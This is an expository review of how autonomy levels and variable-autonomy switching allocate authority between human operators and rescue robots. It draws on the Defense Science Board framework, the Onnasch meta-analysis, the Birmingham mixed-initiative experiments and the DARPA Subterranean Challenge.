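The task force proposed that designers examine a system using three views. The "cognitive echelon" view covers the people at different ranks who use the system. The timeline view covers the phases of a mission, and the trade-space view covers how improving one part of the system's performance may worsen another. The table lists the three ranks in the first view. The right-hand column, which is not part of the framework, gives the nearest role at an emergency.

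| Rank | Functions to divide between people and computers | Nearest emergency role |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Moving the vehicle, running its sensors, communicating, monitoring its condition | Robot operator |
| Section or team | Planning and replanning the mission, coordinating several vehicles | Leader of the rescue team |
| Mission | Assessing the whole situation, choosing plans, preparing for contingencies | Incident commander |

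Designers may assign each function to a person, the computer or both, and the division can change between the start, middle and end of a mission. A robot might plan its own route into a basement, switch to operator steering at the rubble and find its own way out. In the starting phase, planners also specify what authority they will delegate and set limits on the machine's actions. Most autonomy scales leave out these preset limits.

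The third view lists five trade-offs. One is between performing optimally on expected missions and coping with surprises. The Defense Science Board gives the example of military drones. Planners had expected to fly 20 continuous patrols, but demand rose to 85, and a single combat air patrol could need 170 people to support it. Another trade-off is between following a plan efficiently and checking whether the plan still holds. A rescue robot that is very good at following its plan might keep searching a basement after the building had shifted. The remaining three are between central and distributed action, local and global views, and short-term and long-term goals. The report's list and its table swap the descriptions of two of these, which suggests the framework was still in draft. The task force called it a candidate for others to refine.

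For setting operator authority, the framework improves greatly on the 1978 scale by distinguishing the operator from the commander. Its weakness is that it doesn't specify how a "shared" decision is made. If the operator and the computer share the decision to enter an unstable void, that could mean the robot must wait for approval, or that it can go ahead unless the operator objects. The framework has no equivalent to the 1978 scale's separate levels for these two cases. In a later set of slides, *Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems and HADR* (humanitarian assistance and disaster relief), Murphy lists gaps between responsibility and authority among the consequences of unmanned systems. But the framework's "responsibility" heading covers only the balance between short-term and long-term goals.

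The slides also apply the framework to the rescue effort after the Champlain Towers South building collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021. Squads from several agencies made about 600 drone flights to give teams a live view, map the site, record the structure for forensic analysis and inform the public. Only the mapping involved autonomous flight, and people still had to process the images by hand. The squads could have chosen a model with more advanced obstacle avoidance, but they preferred drones that were easy to carry, recharge and operate, indoors or out. Murphy concludes that flying was easy compared with processing the data for quick distribution, so better obstacle avoidance would have improved one capability without improving the whole system.

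This fits the task force's complaint well, since a buyer who ranked the drones by level would probably have picked the wrong one. But the squads also wanted expendable machines, and any sensible comparison of equipment would have shown that, with or without the framework.

The recommendation circulated within the department. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing to industry by the head of the department's autonomy group, repeats that the department "should embrace" the three-part framework. The wording suggests that the framework was still a goal nearly three years later.

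### Where the ambiguity lies

The task force was concerned with design. People who use levels to settle who may decide have further reasons to be careful with them.

A level can refer to what a machine is able to do or to what somebody allows it to do. The task force did not make this criticism explicitly, but it follows directly from the distinction between self-sufficiency and self-directedness that Johnson and colleagues drew in 2011. Suppose two fire services own the same model of robot, which can push through a partition unaided, but only one service requires the operator to approve this first. Both robots will have the same level in the manufacturer's brochure, although their operators have different authority.

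A level may also leave out a power the machine has over the person. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that SAE's scale for driving automation, which car makers use, excludes automated emergency braking, although braking is part of the driving task the scale covers. The ability to brake against the driver's wishes therefore does not raise a car's level.

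A single number also cannot represent several variables that change independently. An airliner's autopilot, automatic throttle and flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer) can each be on or off, which gives eight combinations even before the pilot selects any modes. There is no obvious way to rank autopilot with manual throttle against automatic throttle without autopilot. Several airlines defined levels of automation for their pilots as a simple hierarchy, then dropped the rigid levels after trying them and let pilots choose whichever combination suited the situation, according to a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration cited by Jamieson and Skraaning.

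Defenders of levels agree with the task force that a level applies to a particular task at a particular moment. In her slides *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley notes that the level for a given task can change over time as needed. Her chart shows the level alongside two other choices, which function to automate and when. The two sides disagree about whether people will remember this qualification. "Autonomous drone" is easier to say than "drone that flies its mapping route autonomously and leaves the processing to us", and an incident commander is likely to hear the short version over the radio.

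Like the numbers, the words used for the levels have no settled meaning. The ALFUS discussions showed that "semi-autonomous" can mean either that the operator must approve an action or that the operator can veto it. The meaning of "autonomous" varies too. The Defense Science Board traces it in engineering to the spinning governor that regulated steam engines, and in artificial intelligence to independent thought and action within bounds. The Board itself counted any capability that people delegate to a machine, so even a robot that only keeps its camera level has an autonomous capability. Beer and colleagues found that definitions of robot autonomy also differ on who sets the goal, so "semi-autonomous" could mean partly autonomous in any of several senses.

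### One robot on three scales

For example, the operator of a hypothetical robot tells it to search a basement. The robot chooses the rooms and drives to them by itself. It announces each move as it sets off, and the operator can stop it with a button. When its thermal camera detects a warm shape that may be a person, the robot displays the image with a prompt to approve or reject a victim report to the command post. It sends the report only after the operator approves.

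The 1978 scale and the ten levels of Beer and colleagues are two ways to rate this robot. A third is Endsley and Kiris's five-level scale from 1995, which appears in MITRE's *Lessons lost automation in aviation definition of automation*. At the lowest level, the human decides and acts alone. At the second, decision support, the system makes suggestions. In "consensual" automation the system decides and acts with the human's agreement, in "monitored" automation the human can only veto, and in full automation the human does nothing.

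| Scale | Driving to the next room | Reporting a victim |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 scale | Level 7: acts, then informs the person | Level 5: acts if the person approves |
| Endsley and Kiris | Monitored: the person can only veto | Consensual: the person must agree |
| Beer and colleagues | Executive or supervisory control, depending on how closely the operator watches | Shared control with robot initiative: the robot asks for help |

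The two scales classify the driving differently. "Monitored" implies that the operator has a veto, while level 7 implies that the operator is only informed of the move. Neither is quite right, because the operator can't prevent the robot from setting off but can halt it on the way. The 1978 scale allows a veto only during a period before the action starts, and this robot provides no such period. Endsley and Kiris have only one level between consent and full automation, so that level has to cover every kind of objection.

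Under the first two scales, the robot needs the operator's approval to send the victim report. The third scale's label, "shared control with robot initiative", doesn't specify whether the robot has to wait for an answer. A rescue service that relied on the label could buy a robot that asks for approval, waits ten seconds and then sends the report anyway.

Rating the whole robot with one number gives even worse results. On the 1978 scale, the two tasks are at levels 5 and 7, which average to 6. At level 6, the operator has a limited time to veto an action before it begins, but this robot's operator has no such veto over either task.

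Rating each task separately, rather than averaging the levels, removes much of the trouble. But the separate ratings still leave out facts that the operator and commander need, such as what the robot does when the operator doesn't answer, and whether the operator's "no" erases a sighting or leaves it in a log for someone else to check. Holding still is usually the safe response for a robot at the edge of a void, but if a robot holds back the sighting of a victim, the victim may die. The designer might therefore let it send an "unconfirmed" report after 30 seconds of silence, which would move the task from level 5 to level 6.

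Answers to the five questions about authority describe the robot better than any of the three labels. The operator starts the search, and the robot starts each move within it without needing approval. The operator must approve the robot's reports. The operator can stop the robot but cannot send it to a different room. The team leader drew the boundary of the search, and nobody can change the robot's level because it has only one mode. This description takes four sentences instead of one number, but a commander could read it in half a minute.

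The example shows that a single reader can classify one robot in several ways. Measuring how often trained evaluators disagree would require a separate experiment in which they rated the same machines independently. Complex systems would probably be the hardest to rate. Drawing on their work with process plants, Jamieson and Skraaning report that so many separate controllers, protections and scripts operate together that assigning a level to the whole system is speculative.

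### Whether levels predict how people perform

Ambiguous levels might still be useful if designers could use them to predict how operators would cope. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis in which Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the degrees within each experiment, counting automation as greater if it reached a higher level at one of the four stages of work or extended to a later stage. They then ranked the results and used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings matched. A value of 1 means that performance rises with every increase in automation, −1 means that it falls with every increase, and 0 means that the two have no consistent relationship.

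Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation went with better performance while the automation worked (an average correlation of 0.51 across 16 experiments), but with worse performance when it failed and people had to do the job by hand (−0.34 across nine experiments). With more automation, people also tended to be less aware of the situation (−0.29) and to report less workload (−0.24), though results for both varied a good deal between experiments.

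The pattern was stronger in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, with correlations of 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The researchers suggest that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, and they advise designers to leave operators some part in the choice if taking over by hand matters. In the basement, this would favour software that marks warm shapes on a map over software that decides which room comes next. However, only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 is weak evidence for a design rule.

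Levels were also easier to apply in this method than they would be in everyday use, because Onnasch and colleagues needed to know only which of two versions of a system had more automation. They considered it impossible to rank a system with a high level at an early stage against one with a low level at a later stage, and none of the 18 experiments required it. One researcher assigned the ranks and two co-authors checked them, which guards against mistakes but doesn't measure how well independent raters would agree. The findings therefore support the idea that more automation of the same job has drawbacks, but they don't support comparing a "level 6" drone with a "level 4" ground robot.

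Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the findings apply to complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students, and in one of those four the participants were military personnel working outside their expertise. For routine performance, the four gave correlations of −0.82, 0, 0 and 1. Only one, with air traffic controllers, tested what happened after a failure, and it found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning also describe their own experiment, unpublished at the time, in which licensed nuclear operators worked in a full plant simulator. More automation made no difference to the operators' routine performance or workload, and it improved their awareness, the opposite of the average result in the meta-analysis.

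Four or five experiments with conflicting results don't refute the pattern, and Onnasch and colleagues had found no sign that it depended on the type of participant. But a robot operator at a collapsed building is more like the controllers and nuclear operators than like a student with a few hours' practice. Nobody can yet predict from a system's level of autonomy how well such operators will take over from it.

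### The exchange of 2018

The criticism by Jamieson and Skraaning was part of a wider argument. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* that opened with a paper on the assumptions behind levels by David Kaber, then at North Carolina State University. Kaber, who had helped build one of the best-known scales, conceded that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results, but he still wanted to keep using levels. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he argued that levels are convenient and that researchers have nothing better to offer designers.

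In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) calls for descriptions of how people actually respond at each level, as a basis for more detailed frameworks, and refers to his earlier attempt to do this for SAE's driving levels. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defends the four-stage model he helped create. He argues that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off between routine performance and failure could answer some of Kaber's concerns. Judging by her slides, Endsley's answer is to treat the level as one design choice among several.

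Slides from NASA accept the trade-off but argue that designers can reduce the harm from failures, without losing the benefits of automation, by showing the operator how the automation works. This defence is plausible, since an operator who can see why a robot chose a room should notice a bad choice sooner. In their meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues looked for an effect of better displays and didn't find one, but they had too few experiments to rule it out.

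Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that more detail would make levels useful. After more than 65 years of work on dividing tasks between people and machines, they suspected that the concepts were at fault. They also had evidence from a September 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling. The chief software architect of a production group at Schlumberger, an oilfield services company, said there that a technical group had spent five or six meetings on two of the standard scales. He asked whether anyone in the room found levels useful, and nobody did.

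They also object that the focus on levels draws attention away from other questions. When they worked on plans for highly automated nuclear plants, they had to decide whether operators should deal with many automated agents or with one that represented the rest, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should talk to it. The research on levels gave them no guidance. Rescue teams face the same choice. If the robot asks its question on a shared channel instead of only in the operator's headset, the team leader can object too, but two people may then give it different answers.

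Most of this exchange is about using levels for prediction, which they do badly. To set operator authority, a rescue service needs an accurate account of who may approve what on its own robot, rather than a general law about level 5. Jamieson and Skraaning warn that adding more stages, functions and circumstances to the levels will end in a separate description of every arrangement. That would be a failure for a scientist who wants general predictions, but a separate description of the robot in use that day is close to ideal for an incident commander.

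### The ambiguity in newer scales

Scales published since then still have some of the old problems. On the 2026 scale for brain-controlled kitchen robots, level 2 covers both automatic travel and closely directed handling. Someone who knows only that a robot is at level 3 can tell how little the user has to ask for, but not whether the user can stop the arm while it is reaching for a glass.

*Toward Autonomous Clinics*, from the same year, is more practical. It keeps levels for clinical robots but adds, beside the label, a list of who holds which authority. This addresses the task force's complaint about neglecting the human half of the system while keeping the familiar numbers. The label for the robot in the basement might still be "level 7 driving, level 5 reporting", but the list would also specify that the operator can stop the robot but cannot redirect it, and who is accountable if the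 robot fails to report a victim.

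## Rescue robots that change level during a mission

A robot with variable autonomy can move between several levels of autonomy during a mission. The fourth question about authority, who can change the level, matters more here than for a robot with a single mode, because changing the level also changes what the operator may decide next.

In human-initiative switching, only the operator may change the robot's level of autonomy. In mixed-initiative switching, either the operator or the software may change it. Researchers have also tried, mainly for comparison, robot-initiative switching, in which only the software may change it. In shared control, the level stays the same while the software blends the operator's commands with its own, and the operator usually cannot control how it blends them.

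### Four modes on the Idaho robot

In 2002 a forerunner of today's Idaho National Laboratory took a robot with four modes to a rescue competition in Edmonton, Canada. The laboratory used robots to inspect hazardous sites, and its earlier machines had been either teleoperated or fully autonomous. *Dynamic-Autonomy for Urban Search and Rescue* (Bruemmer, Dudenhoeffer and Marble, 2002) describes a wheeled robot with an ordinary camera, a thermal camera, a laser range finder, 17 sonar sensors and touch-sensitive bumpers.

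| Mode | What the operator does | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Controls every movement | Obeys, but stops if it detects that communications have failed |
| Safe mode | Directs the movements | Stops just before a collision, and refuses a task if it lacks the power or the sensing to do it safely |
| Shared control | Gives occasional directions, often when the robot asks | Chooses its own path, reacting to what it senses within about 6 to 10 metres |
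| Full autonomy | Sets a task, such as searching an area circled on the map | Plans the whole route and carries out the search |

In safe mode, the robot can veto the operator's commands. The 1978 scale has no level for this because it gives only the human a veto. Bruemmer and colleagues considered the robot's veto a benefit because operators could drive faster and more confidently if a mistake was unlikely to wreck the robot.

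A robot that avoids all contact can't push open a door, however, so the designers let the operator override the protection. The operator could also set a limit on resistance. The robot estimated resistance from its battery current, acceleration and wheel speed, and stopped when the estimate passed the limit. The operator could therefore push a chair aside without straining the robot against a wall.

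Bruemmer and colleagues called the interaction "mixed-initiative" because both the person and the robot could act on their own judgement. They hoped for robots that could also change modes themselves, but in the system they describe, the user set the level of control. The software could only block a command within a level. A buyer who sees "mixed-initiative" in a brochure needs to ask which decisions the software can make on its own.

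The team's most successful competition runs were mainly in shared control. Full autonomy suffered because the mapping software did not yet work with the rest of the system, and without a map the operator struggled to remember where the robot was. The builders' own account covers one event and includes no measured comparison between modes.

Operators may not use all of a robot's modes. As Chiou, Talha and Stolkin recount in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023), Marble and colleagues gave users about 20 minutes to familiarize themselves with a rescue robot with several levels of autonomy, followed by practice tasks. Some users rejected the autonomous modes and kept to the more manual ones. The researchers suspected that too little training was the reason, but they thought 20 minutes was realistic for people who would train once and rarely use the robot.

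### How the Birmingham software decides to switch

Manolis Chiou and colleagues at the University of Birmingham tested whether software, as well as the operator, should be able to change a robot's level of autonomy. Their robot, a small wheeled Pioneer-3DX with a camera and a laser range finder, had two levels. In teleoperation, the operator drove it with a joypad. In autonomy, the operator clicked a point on a map, and the robot planned a route and drove there. The operator could switch between the two with a button on the joypad.

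Early work on these robots used human-initiative switching, in which the operator decides when to change the level of autonomy. Chiou's doctoral thesis, *Flexible Robotic Control via Co-operation* (2017), reports that people navigated a simulated arena better when they could switch between teleoperation and autonomy than when they had only one of them. One participant switched 37 times, briefly taking control wherever he thought the robot was driving badly, such as at sharp corners.

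Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, then gave the software the same right. To judge whether the robot is doing badly, the software runs a second route planner on an idealised map without unexpected obstacles. This planner continually calculates how fast the robot ought to be moving towards its destination. The error at time t is the difference between that ideal speed and the robot's actual speed:

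e(t) = ideal speed − actual speed

A brief stop shouldn't trigger a change, so the software smooths the error by mixing each new reading with the previous average:

E(t) = 0.06 × e(t) + 0.94 × E(t − 1)

In the original version, the software changed the level when E exceeded 0.07 metres per second. The robot's limited acceleration caps the error at 0.1 metres per second, which is the error when the robot is standing still but should be moving. If E starts at zero and the robot suddenly stops, E after n readings is 0.1 × (1 − 0.94ⁿ), which passes 0.07 at the twentieth reading.

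The researchers chose these numbers by replaying the runs of earlier human operators and searching for the values that best reproduced the moments when those operators had switched level. In a pilot test, the software still changed level far too often, so they replaced the single threshold with fuzzy logic, which grades the error as small, medium or large, with some overlap between the grades. The new version switches only if the error is large and the robot is not reversing, because a reversing robot is probably getting out of a tight space.

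The rule measures poor progress but not its cause. It switches control from the robot to the operator or from the operator to the robot, so it can respond to a struggling robot as well as a distracted operator. This works only if the other party can do better, the operator is willing to switch, and the destination hasn't changed.

The software changes level in either direction without anyone's approval. It sounds an alarm like an aircraft's engine-failure warning, announces the new level in a synthetic voice and displays a notice. On the 1978 scale, the decision to change level is at level 7, except that the operator can reverse it by pressing the button. The operator still sets the destination. The researchers fixed the limits in advance when they tuned the rule.

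### What the experiments found

In the simulated experiment, 16 people, mostly male students in their early twenties, drove from one end of an 11 by 13.5 metre arena to the other and back. In one area, the experimenters added noise to the laser readings, which made the autonomous driving worse. In another, they distracted the participants with a puzzle about rotated three-dimensional objects, which they asked them to prioritise over driving. The participants used mixed-initiative and robot-initiative switching, and the researchers compared the results with the same people's human-initiative runs from seven months earlier.

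The other experiment used a real robot on a floor of the university's computer science building. Twelve volunteers, eight of whom had taken part before, searched three areas for victims and hazard signs. A toy meerkat stood for a living victim and a teddy bear for a dead one. After searching each area, the operator marked the finds and the robot's path on a paper floor plan, as rescue operators often have to do for their team. A box that was not on the robot's map narrowed one doorway, and shiny surfaces interfered with its laser. Each volunteer tried teleoperation, human-initiative switching and mixed-initiative switching, in varying order.

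| Who may change the level | Mean time, simulated robot | Mean time, real robot | Changes per run, simulated | Changes per run, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (teleoperation only) | Not in this comparison | 366 s | – | – |
| Operator only | 419 s | 328 s | 10.4 | 9.1 |
| Software only | 392 s | Not tested | 3.1 | – |
| Operator or software | 374 s | 350 s | 13.6 (1.3 by the software) | 15.1 (3.4 by the software) |

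In simulation, mixed-initiative switching was about 11 per cent faster than human-initiative switching. Participants also rated the workload lower, at 33 against 44 on a standard questionnaire, and solved the puzzles faster. The number of collisions did not differ significantly. Several participants said they trusted the software to keep the robot moving while they were busy.

But everyone had done the human-initiative runs first, so practice may explain part of the gain. Chiou and colleagues point out that robot-initiative switching also beat human-initiative switching, even though operators couldn't use any skill they had gained in choosing when to switch. They could still have become better at driving and at the puzzles. The software made only 1.3 changes per mixed-initiative run on average, and none for four of the 16 people, so its direct contribution to the 44-second saving was probably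 modest.

With the real robot, human-initiative switching was about 10 per cent faster than teleoperation, a statistically significant difference. Mixed-initiative switching fell between the two in speed and did not differ significantly from either. Workload ratings from the questionnaire were 39 for teleoperation, 26 for human-initiative switching and 30 for mixed-initiative switching. The difference between the last two was too small to detect with so few participants.

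Chiou, Talha and Stolkin later studied the effect of practice. Twenty people each made five runs with a simulated robot, ten using human-initiative switching and ten using mixed-initiative switching. The two groups navigated equally well, and both were still improving after about an hour and a quarter. A small difference could easily go undetected with only ten people per group. Even so, the three experiments together give good reason to let an operator switch levels, but little reason to let the software switch them too if the aim is speed.

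### When the operator and the software fight for control

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin blamed the weaker result with the real robot on conflicts for control, in which the operator and the software repeatedly take control from each other. In one typical case, the operator drove towards a hazard sign to read it more clearly. The software still had the centre of the room as the destination, so it counted the detour as lost progress and switched to autonomy. The operator hadn't finished and pressed the button to take back control.

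After each change, the software could not switch again for a couple of seconds. The conflicts lasted longer than this pause, so it didn't prevent them. The rule about reversing didn't help either, because the software can't easily distinguish a person driving forwards to inspect something from a person who is lost.

Chiou and colleagues inferred the conflicts from participants' comments and the number of level changes. Mixed-initiative runs had about six more changes than human-initiative runs. The software made 3.4 of these, and the operators made about 2.6 more changes than they had in human-initiative runs, as one would expect if they were taking control back. Runs with more software changes also took longer (a correlation of 0.68), though slow operators may have triggered more of those changes. Some participants found the software intrusive, and others thought it unnecessary because the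 button was so easy to use.

The operator and the robot could each override the other immediately, so neither had the final say. A robot that turns back halfway through a correction on an unstable slab could do more damage than if it had completed either plan.

A later design tries to prevent the conflict by giving the software more information about the operator. Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, added a webcam that estimates from the angle of the head whether the operator is watching the screen. Another program estimates where the operator is trying to go. The software then applies its rules in order of importance:

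- If the operator is looking away and the robot is driving itself, leave it in autonomy.
- If the operator is looking away while steering a moving robot, switch to autonomy.
- If the operator is watching and appears to be exploring, leave the operator in control.
- Otherwise, use the earlier rule about speed.

Thirteen people tried the old and new versions in a simulated disaster site. Average collisions per run fell from 1.23 with the old version to 0.23 with the new one, and the number of people who had no collisions rose from five to ten. The printed p-value for this result is 0.23, which would not be significant, but the test statistic corresponds to about 0.02, so the printed value is probably a misprint. Completion times hardly changed. Panagopoulos and colleagues also report fewer conflicts, which they counted from the experimenters' notes and from participants who called out when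 they felt one.

The ranking protects the operator by preventing the software from handing the robot to someone who isn't looking or interrupting someone it has classified as exploring. But the operator now depends on how well the software detects attention from their face and infers their intention. A rescue operator may keep steering while glancing at a paper plan or turning to answer the team leader, and the webcam-based system may classify that as inattention. The software also uses prior knowledge of the site to recognise exploration, and that knowledge may be out of date after a collapse.

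Another solution, which Panagopoulos and colleagues attribute to Owan and colleagues, is to transfer control only when both the operator and the software agree. This gives the operator the right of approval found at level 5 of the 1978 scale, but it also lets the software block the operator from taking back control of the robot. A rescue service could avoid this by requiring only the operator's consent, though control still couldn't change hands if the operator were unconscious or too busy to answer.

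Chiou and colleagues have also worked on negotiation, in which the operator and the software both make more concessions over time. An operator might refuse to hand over control in the middle of a manoeuvre, while the software's request becomes more forceful as the danger grows. Chiou and colleagues suggest that the software should give the reason for its request. An operator who hears "no progress towards the room centre" can tell that the software has the wrong destination.

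*Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) reports a user study of communication in shared control. The study compares teleoperation of a robot arm, ordinary blending of commands, and blending in which the robot also signals its guidance to the operator. In some trials the participants change their minds about which object to grasp, much as the Birmingham operators changed their destination. The study defines disagreement as one minus the average cosine of the angle between the human's and the robot's commands. The score is 0 if the commands point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. A similar measure could help rescue researchers detect a conflict before either the operator or the robot takes control.

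### Responders who corrected the robot's plans

Operators can also intervene without driving the robot by joystick. Gianni, Nardi and colleagues (2016), in *MIOM*, built an interface for a tracked rescue robot that lets the operator correct the software's assessments and plans. The robot colours a three-dimensional map to show where it estimates it can drive, then plans a path and follows it. The operator can mark a patch of ground as easier or harder to cross, add waypoints, draw the path by hand or lower the robot's maximum speed.

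The operator also chooses the driving mode, which can be teleoperation, shared or autonomous. In the shared mode, either the operator steers and the robot adjusts its flippers (small movable tracks that help it climb), or the robot steers and the operator adjusts the flippers. In the autonomous mode the robot does both, though it may follow a path the operator drew. Only the operator changes the mode, so the switching is human-initiative, although the paper's title uses the term "mixed-initiative".

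Ten trained operators used the robot to search a collapsed former hospital in Calambrone, Italy, for dummies and hazard signs. At first they relied on the robot's own planners, trying one planning method after another and asking for new routes. When the planners kept failing on the difficult ground, the operators switched to placing waypoints and drawing paths themselves, and rarely had to delete what they had drawn. While the robot was moving, they used the stop button and flipper controls heavily and often slowed it down.

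Gianni and colleagues conclude that operators were still far from trusting the robot's modes. Caution would explain the operators' interventions equally well, since the tracks could slip and send the robot into an obstacle. The published results from the hospital are counts of button presses with no comparison group, so they show how the operators intervened but not whether they found victims sooner or in greater numbers.

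The drawn path is the most useful part of the design for operator authority. Unlike at level 9 of Endsley and Kaber's scale, intervening doesn't lower the robot's level, because the operator can override a bad route while the robot keeps driving. This feature might have prevented some of the Birmingham conflicts, because an operator who wanted to read a sign could have given the software a new destination instead of working against the old one.

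### Why the 2022 nuclear exercise report recommended variable autonomy

In practice, the main argument for variable autonomy is that teleoperation is hard. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (Chiou, Epsimos et al., 2022) describes a five-day exercise in Karlsruhe with KHG, the emergency organisation that the German nuclear industry set up in 1977. KHG's robots had no autonomous capabilities. Each had one operator, who worked from a control room on a truck, and the head of the operation could intervene in the robot's task if necessary.

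In the main mission, a trainee had to drive a robot to a closed door, hook the handle with a wire loop, and back the robot away while moving its arm. The robot then climbed a steep ramp at the doorway. Inside, the trainee had to find an object the size of an AA battery and put it in a shielded container before bringing the robot out again. Three trainees took about 65 minutes on average, and two of them needed instructions from a person standing near the robot, which would be unsafe in a real radiation accident.

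The researchers, who took part as trainees, concluded that the demands on the operator's attention were the main obstacle to good performance. The operator had to interpret narrow, delayed camera pictures and control a complicated machine at the same time. Better displays would help with the pictures but would not make manual control easier. The report therefore recommends autonomous functions, such as help with driving through a hazardous area, that the operator can turn on when needed and turn off to make fine movements manually.

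According to the report, variable autonomy would also let emergency organisations add one function at a time while keeping a person in control, which matters because they distrust new technology that has not been thoroughly tested. Professional operators at KHG told the researchers that they wanted this gradual change.

The exercise is good evidence that operators need help but weaker evidence that switching levels will provide it, because it did not test variable autonomy. Several of the report's authors were also already developing variable autonomy. Much of the difficulty came from handling objects with the robot's arm, whereas the Birmingham experiments had measured only navigation. If KHG adopted variable autonomy, the Birmingham results would favour starting with functions that only the operator can switch on.

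Newer systems still let the operator take over. In *MOSAIC* (2026), Oberacker, Richter and colleagues describe a trial that imitated prospecting on the Moon, in which one person supervised five robots. The robots could work out their own tasks, carry out tasks the operator specified, or accept direct control, which overrode the other two levels. The team completed 82.3 per cent of its assigned tasks although one robot failed completely. Even with an autonomy ratio of 86 per cent, the operator's workload was 78.2 per cent.

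*Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025) describes robots that take apart electric-car batteries and whose objectives the operator can change in ordinary language while they work. It also cites a system that learns when to change autonomy level and outperformed teams with fixed levels. Neither this paper nor the Moon trial compared human-initiative with mixed-initiative switching in a rescue, so neither changes the Birmingham findings.

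### Overriding a robot over a weak or broken link

An operator can use the switch button only while its signal reaches the robot. At the 2002 competition, the Idaho robot's video and wireless network links dropped out at times, but a separate low-bandwidth radio link lost no data. With only the radio link, an operator can still send a stop command but may not see whether the robot needs to stop. KHG carries a relay station on a heavy tracked robot for use inside buildings and has a 34-metre mast for outdoor work. The robot in Calambrone could map radio strength, which helped its operator avoid areas with poor coverage.

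A slow link also makes an override less effective. In one of the Birmingham offices, weak Wi-Fi delayed both the commands and the pictures. The robot's top speed was 0.4 metres per second. If each delay were one second, the robot could travel 0.8 metres after its camera recorded a hazard, far enough to go over the edge of a hole, before it began to respond, even if the operator reacted instantly.

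Human-initiative switching is impossible if the link fails completely. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin therefore argue that mixed-initiative switching is worth having even if it is no faster, because the software could change the level when the operator can't. They did not test this, and it would require the switching software to run on the robot, since a program on the operator's laptop would lose contact too.

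Their rule would need changes before a rescue team could rely on it for this purpose. If the link broke during teleoperation and the robot stopped, the software would register a large error, switch to autonomy and send the robot on to its last destination, which might be deeper in the building and further out of range. If the robot then got stuck, the software would switch back to teleoperation and wait for commands the operator couldn't send.

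In teleoperation, the Idaho robot stops when communications fail, which is more predictable but may leave it blocking the only passage. A third option is for the robot to drive back along the known route until the signal returns. The right choice depends on the building, so someone has to make it before the robot goes in, and the incident commander needs to know it. The team also has to decide who has control when the link comes back, because an operator who takes the joypad without knowing that the robot has changed level could start a new conflict as soon as they move it.

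## Sixteen search missions with and without an operator

The Birmingham operators had one robot each. An operator with several robots can't drive them all at once, so most of them have to work unaided most of the time. The Subterranean Challenge (SubT) tested how well one person could supervise such a team. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran the competition to improve exploration of underground places too dangerous for soldiers or first responders. DARPA's event page, *Subterranean Challenge*, lists eight teams with physical robots for the final at the Mega Cavern in Louisville, Kentucky, in September 2021.

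The robots searched tunnels, underground structures and caves that the teams had not seen before. They looked for objects such as backpacks, ropes, drills, and heated mannequins representing survivors. A team scored a point for each object it identified correctly and located to within 5 metres. The final round lasted an hour, with 40 objects on the course, and each team could submit at most 45 reports.

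Only one member of each team, the "Human Supervisor", could communicate with the robots once they had entered the course. According to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022), the rule was meant to limit human intervention and push teams towards autonomy. It seems to have worked, as *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) describes a final run in which the supervisor of four robots teleoperated them only to launch each one and to intervene five times afterwards.

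### Directed autonomy and the review of finds

CSIRO Data61, a team from Australia's national science agency and two partners, tied for the top score of 23 points in the final but came second on a tie-break. Its operator could use four modes. Two of them, teleoperation and waypoints that a robot drove to by itself, were familiar from single robots. In full autonomy, the robots chose all their own tasks. In directed autonomy, which the team found most effective, they still chose their own tasks, but the operator could assign extra ones or mark areas as more important.

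The robots divided the work by bidding on tasks, and the bids determined which robot was best placed and equipped for each one. They shared their maps, so any robot could explore a branch that another had passed by. If the operator added a task, such as going to a certain point, the robots bid on that too.

The operator could also draw a priority region on the map, which could apply either to the ground inside it or to any path that crossed it. The second kind suited a tunnel of unknown length because the operator had to mark only the entrance. A priority region influences the robots' choices but doesn't direct any particular robot, so an operator who wants to get a specific robot out of a room needs a more direct command.

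Reporting, by contrast, needed the operator because the team had set its object detectors to raise many false alarms. Stricter settings would have missed too many real objects in unfamiliar surroundings. The team had 45 reports for 40 objects, so it could not submit every detection. Software on the robots shortened the list by grouping repeated sightings of the same object. The operator then compared each picture with its position on the map and decided whether to send the report.

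Movement and reporting therefore had different levels of autonomy at the same time. On the 1978 scale, movement in directed autonomy was roughly at level 7, because the robots set off without asking and the operator saw this on the map but could still redirect them. Reporting was at level 5, because the operator had to approve each report before it was sent. In "full autonomy", only movement was fully automatic.

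### How the missions compared the two conditions

In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) used the CSIRO system to measure what the operator added. The 16 missions lasted ten hours in total, but only 12 compared robots with and without an operator's direction.

The other four missions were hour-long runs in natural caves at Chillagoe, Queensland, and all had an operator. The team had staged them earlier, after the pandemic forced DARPA to cancel its cave event. The robots and operators found 16 of 44 objects. The operators teleoperated robots for less than nine minutes of the four hours, and sending robots to new areas led to two extra finds. The operators had directed the robots so little that the researchers designed the controlled experiment to test whether the robots needed direction.

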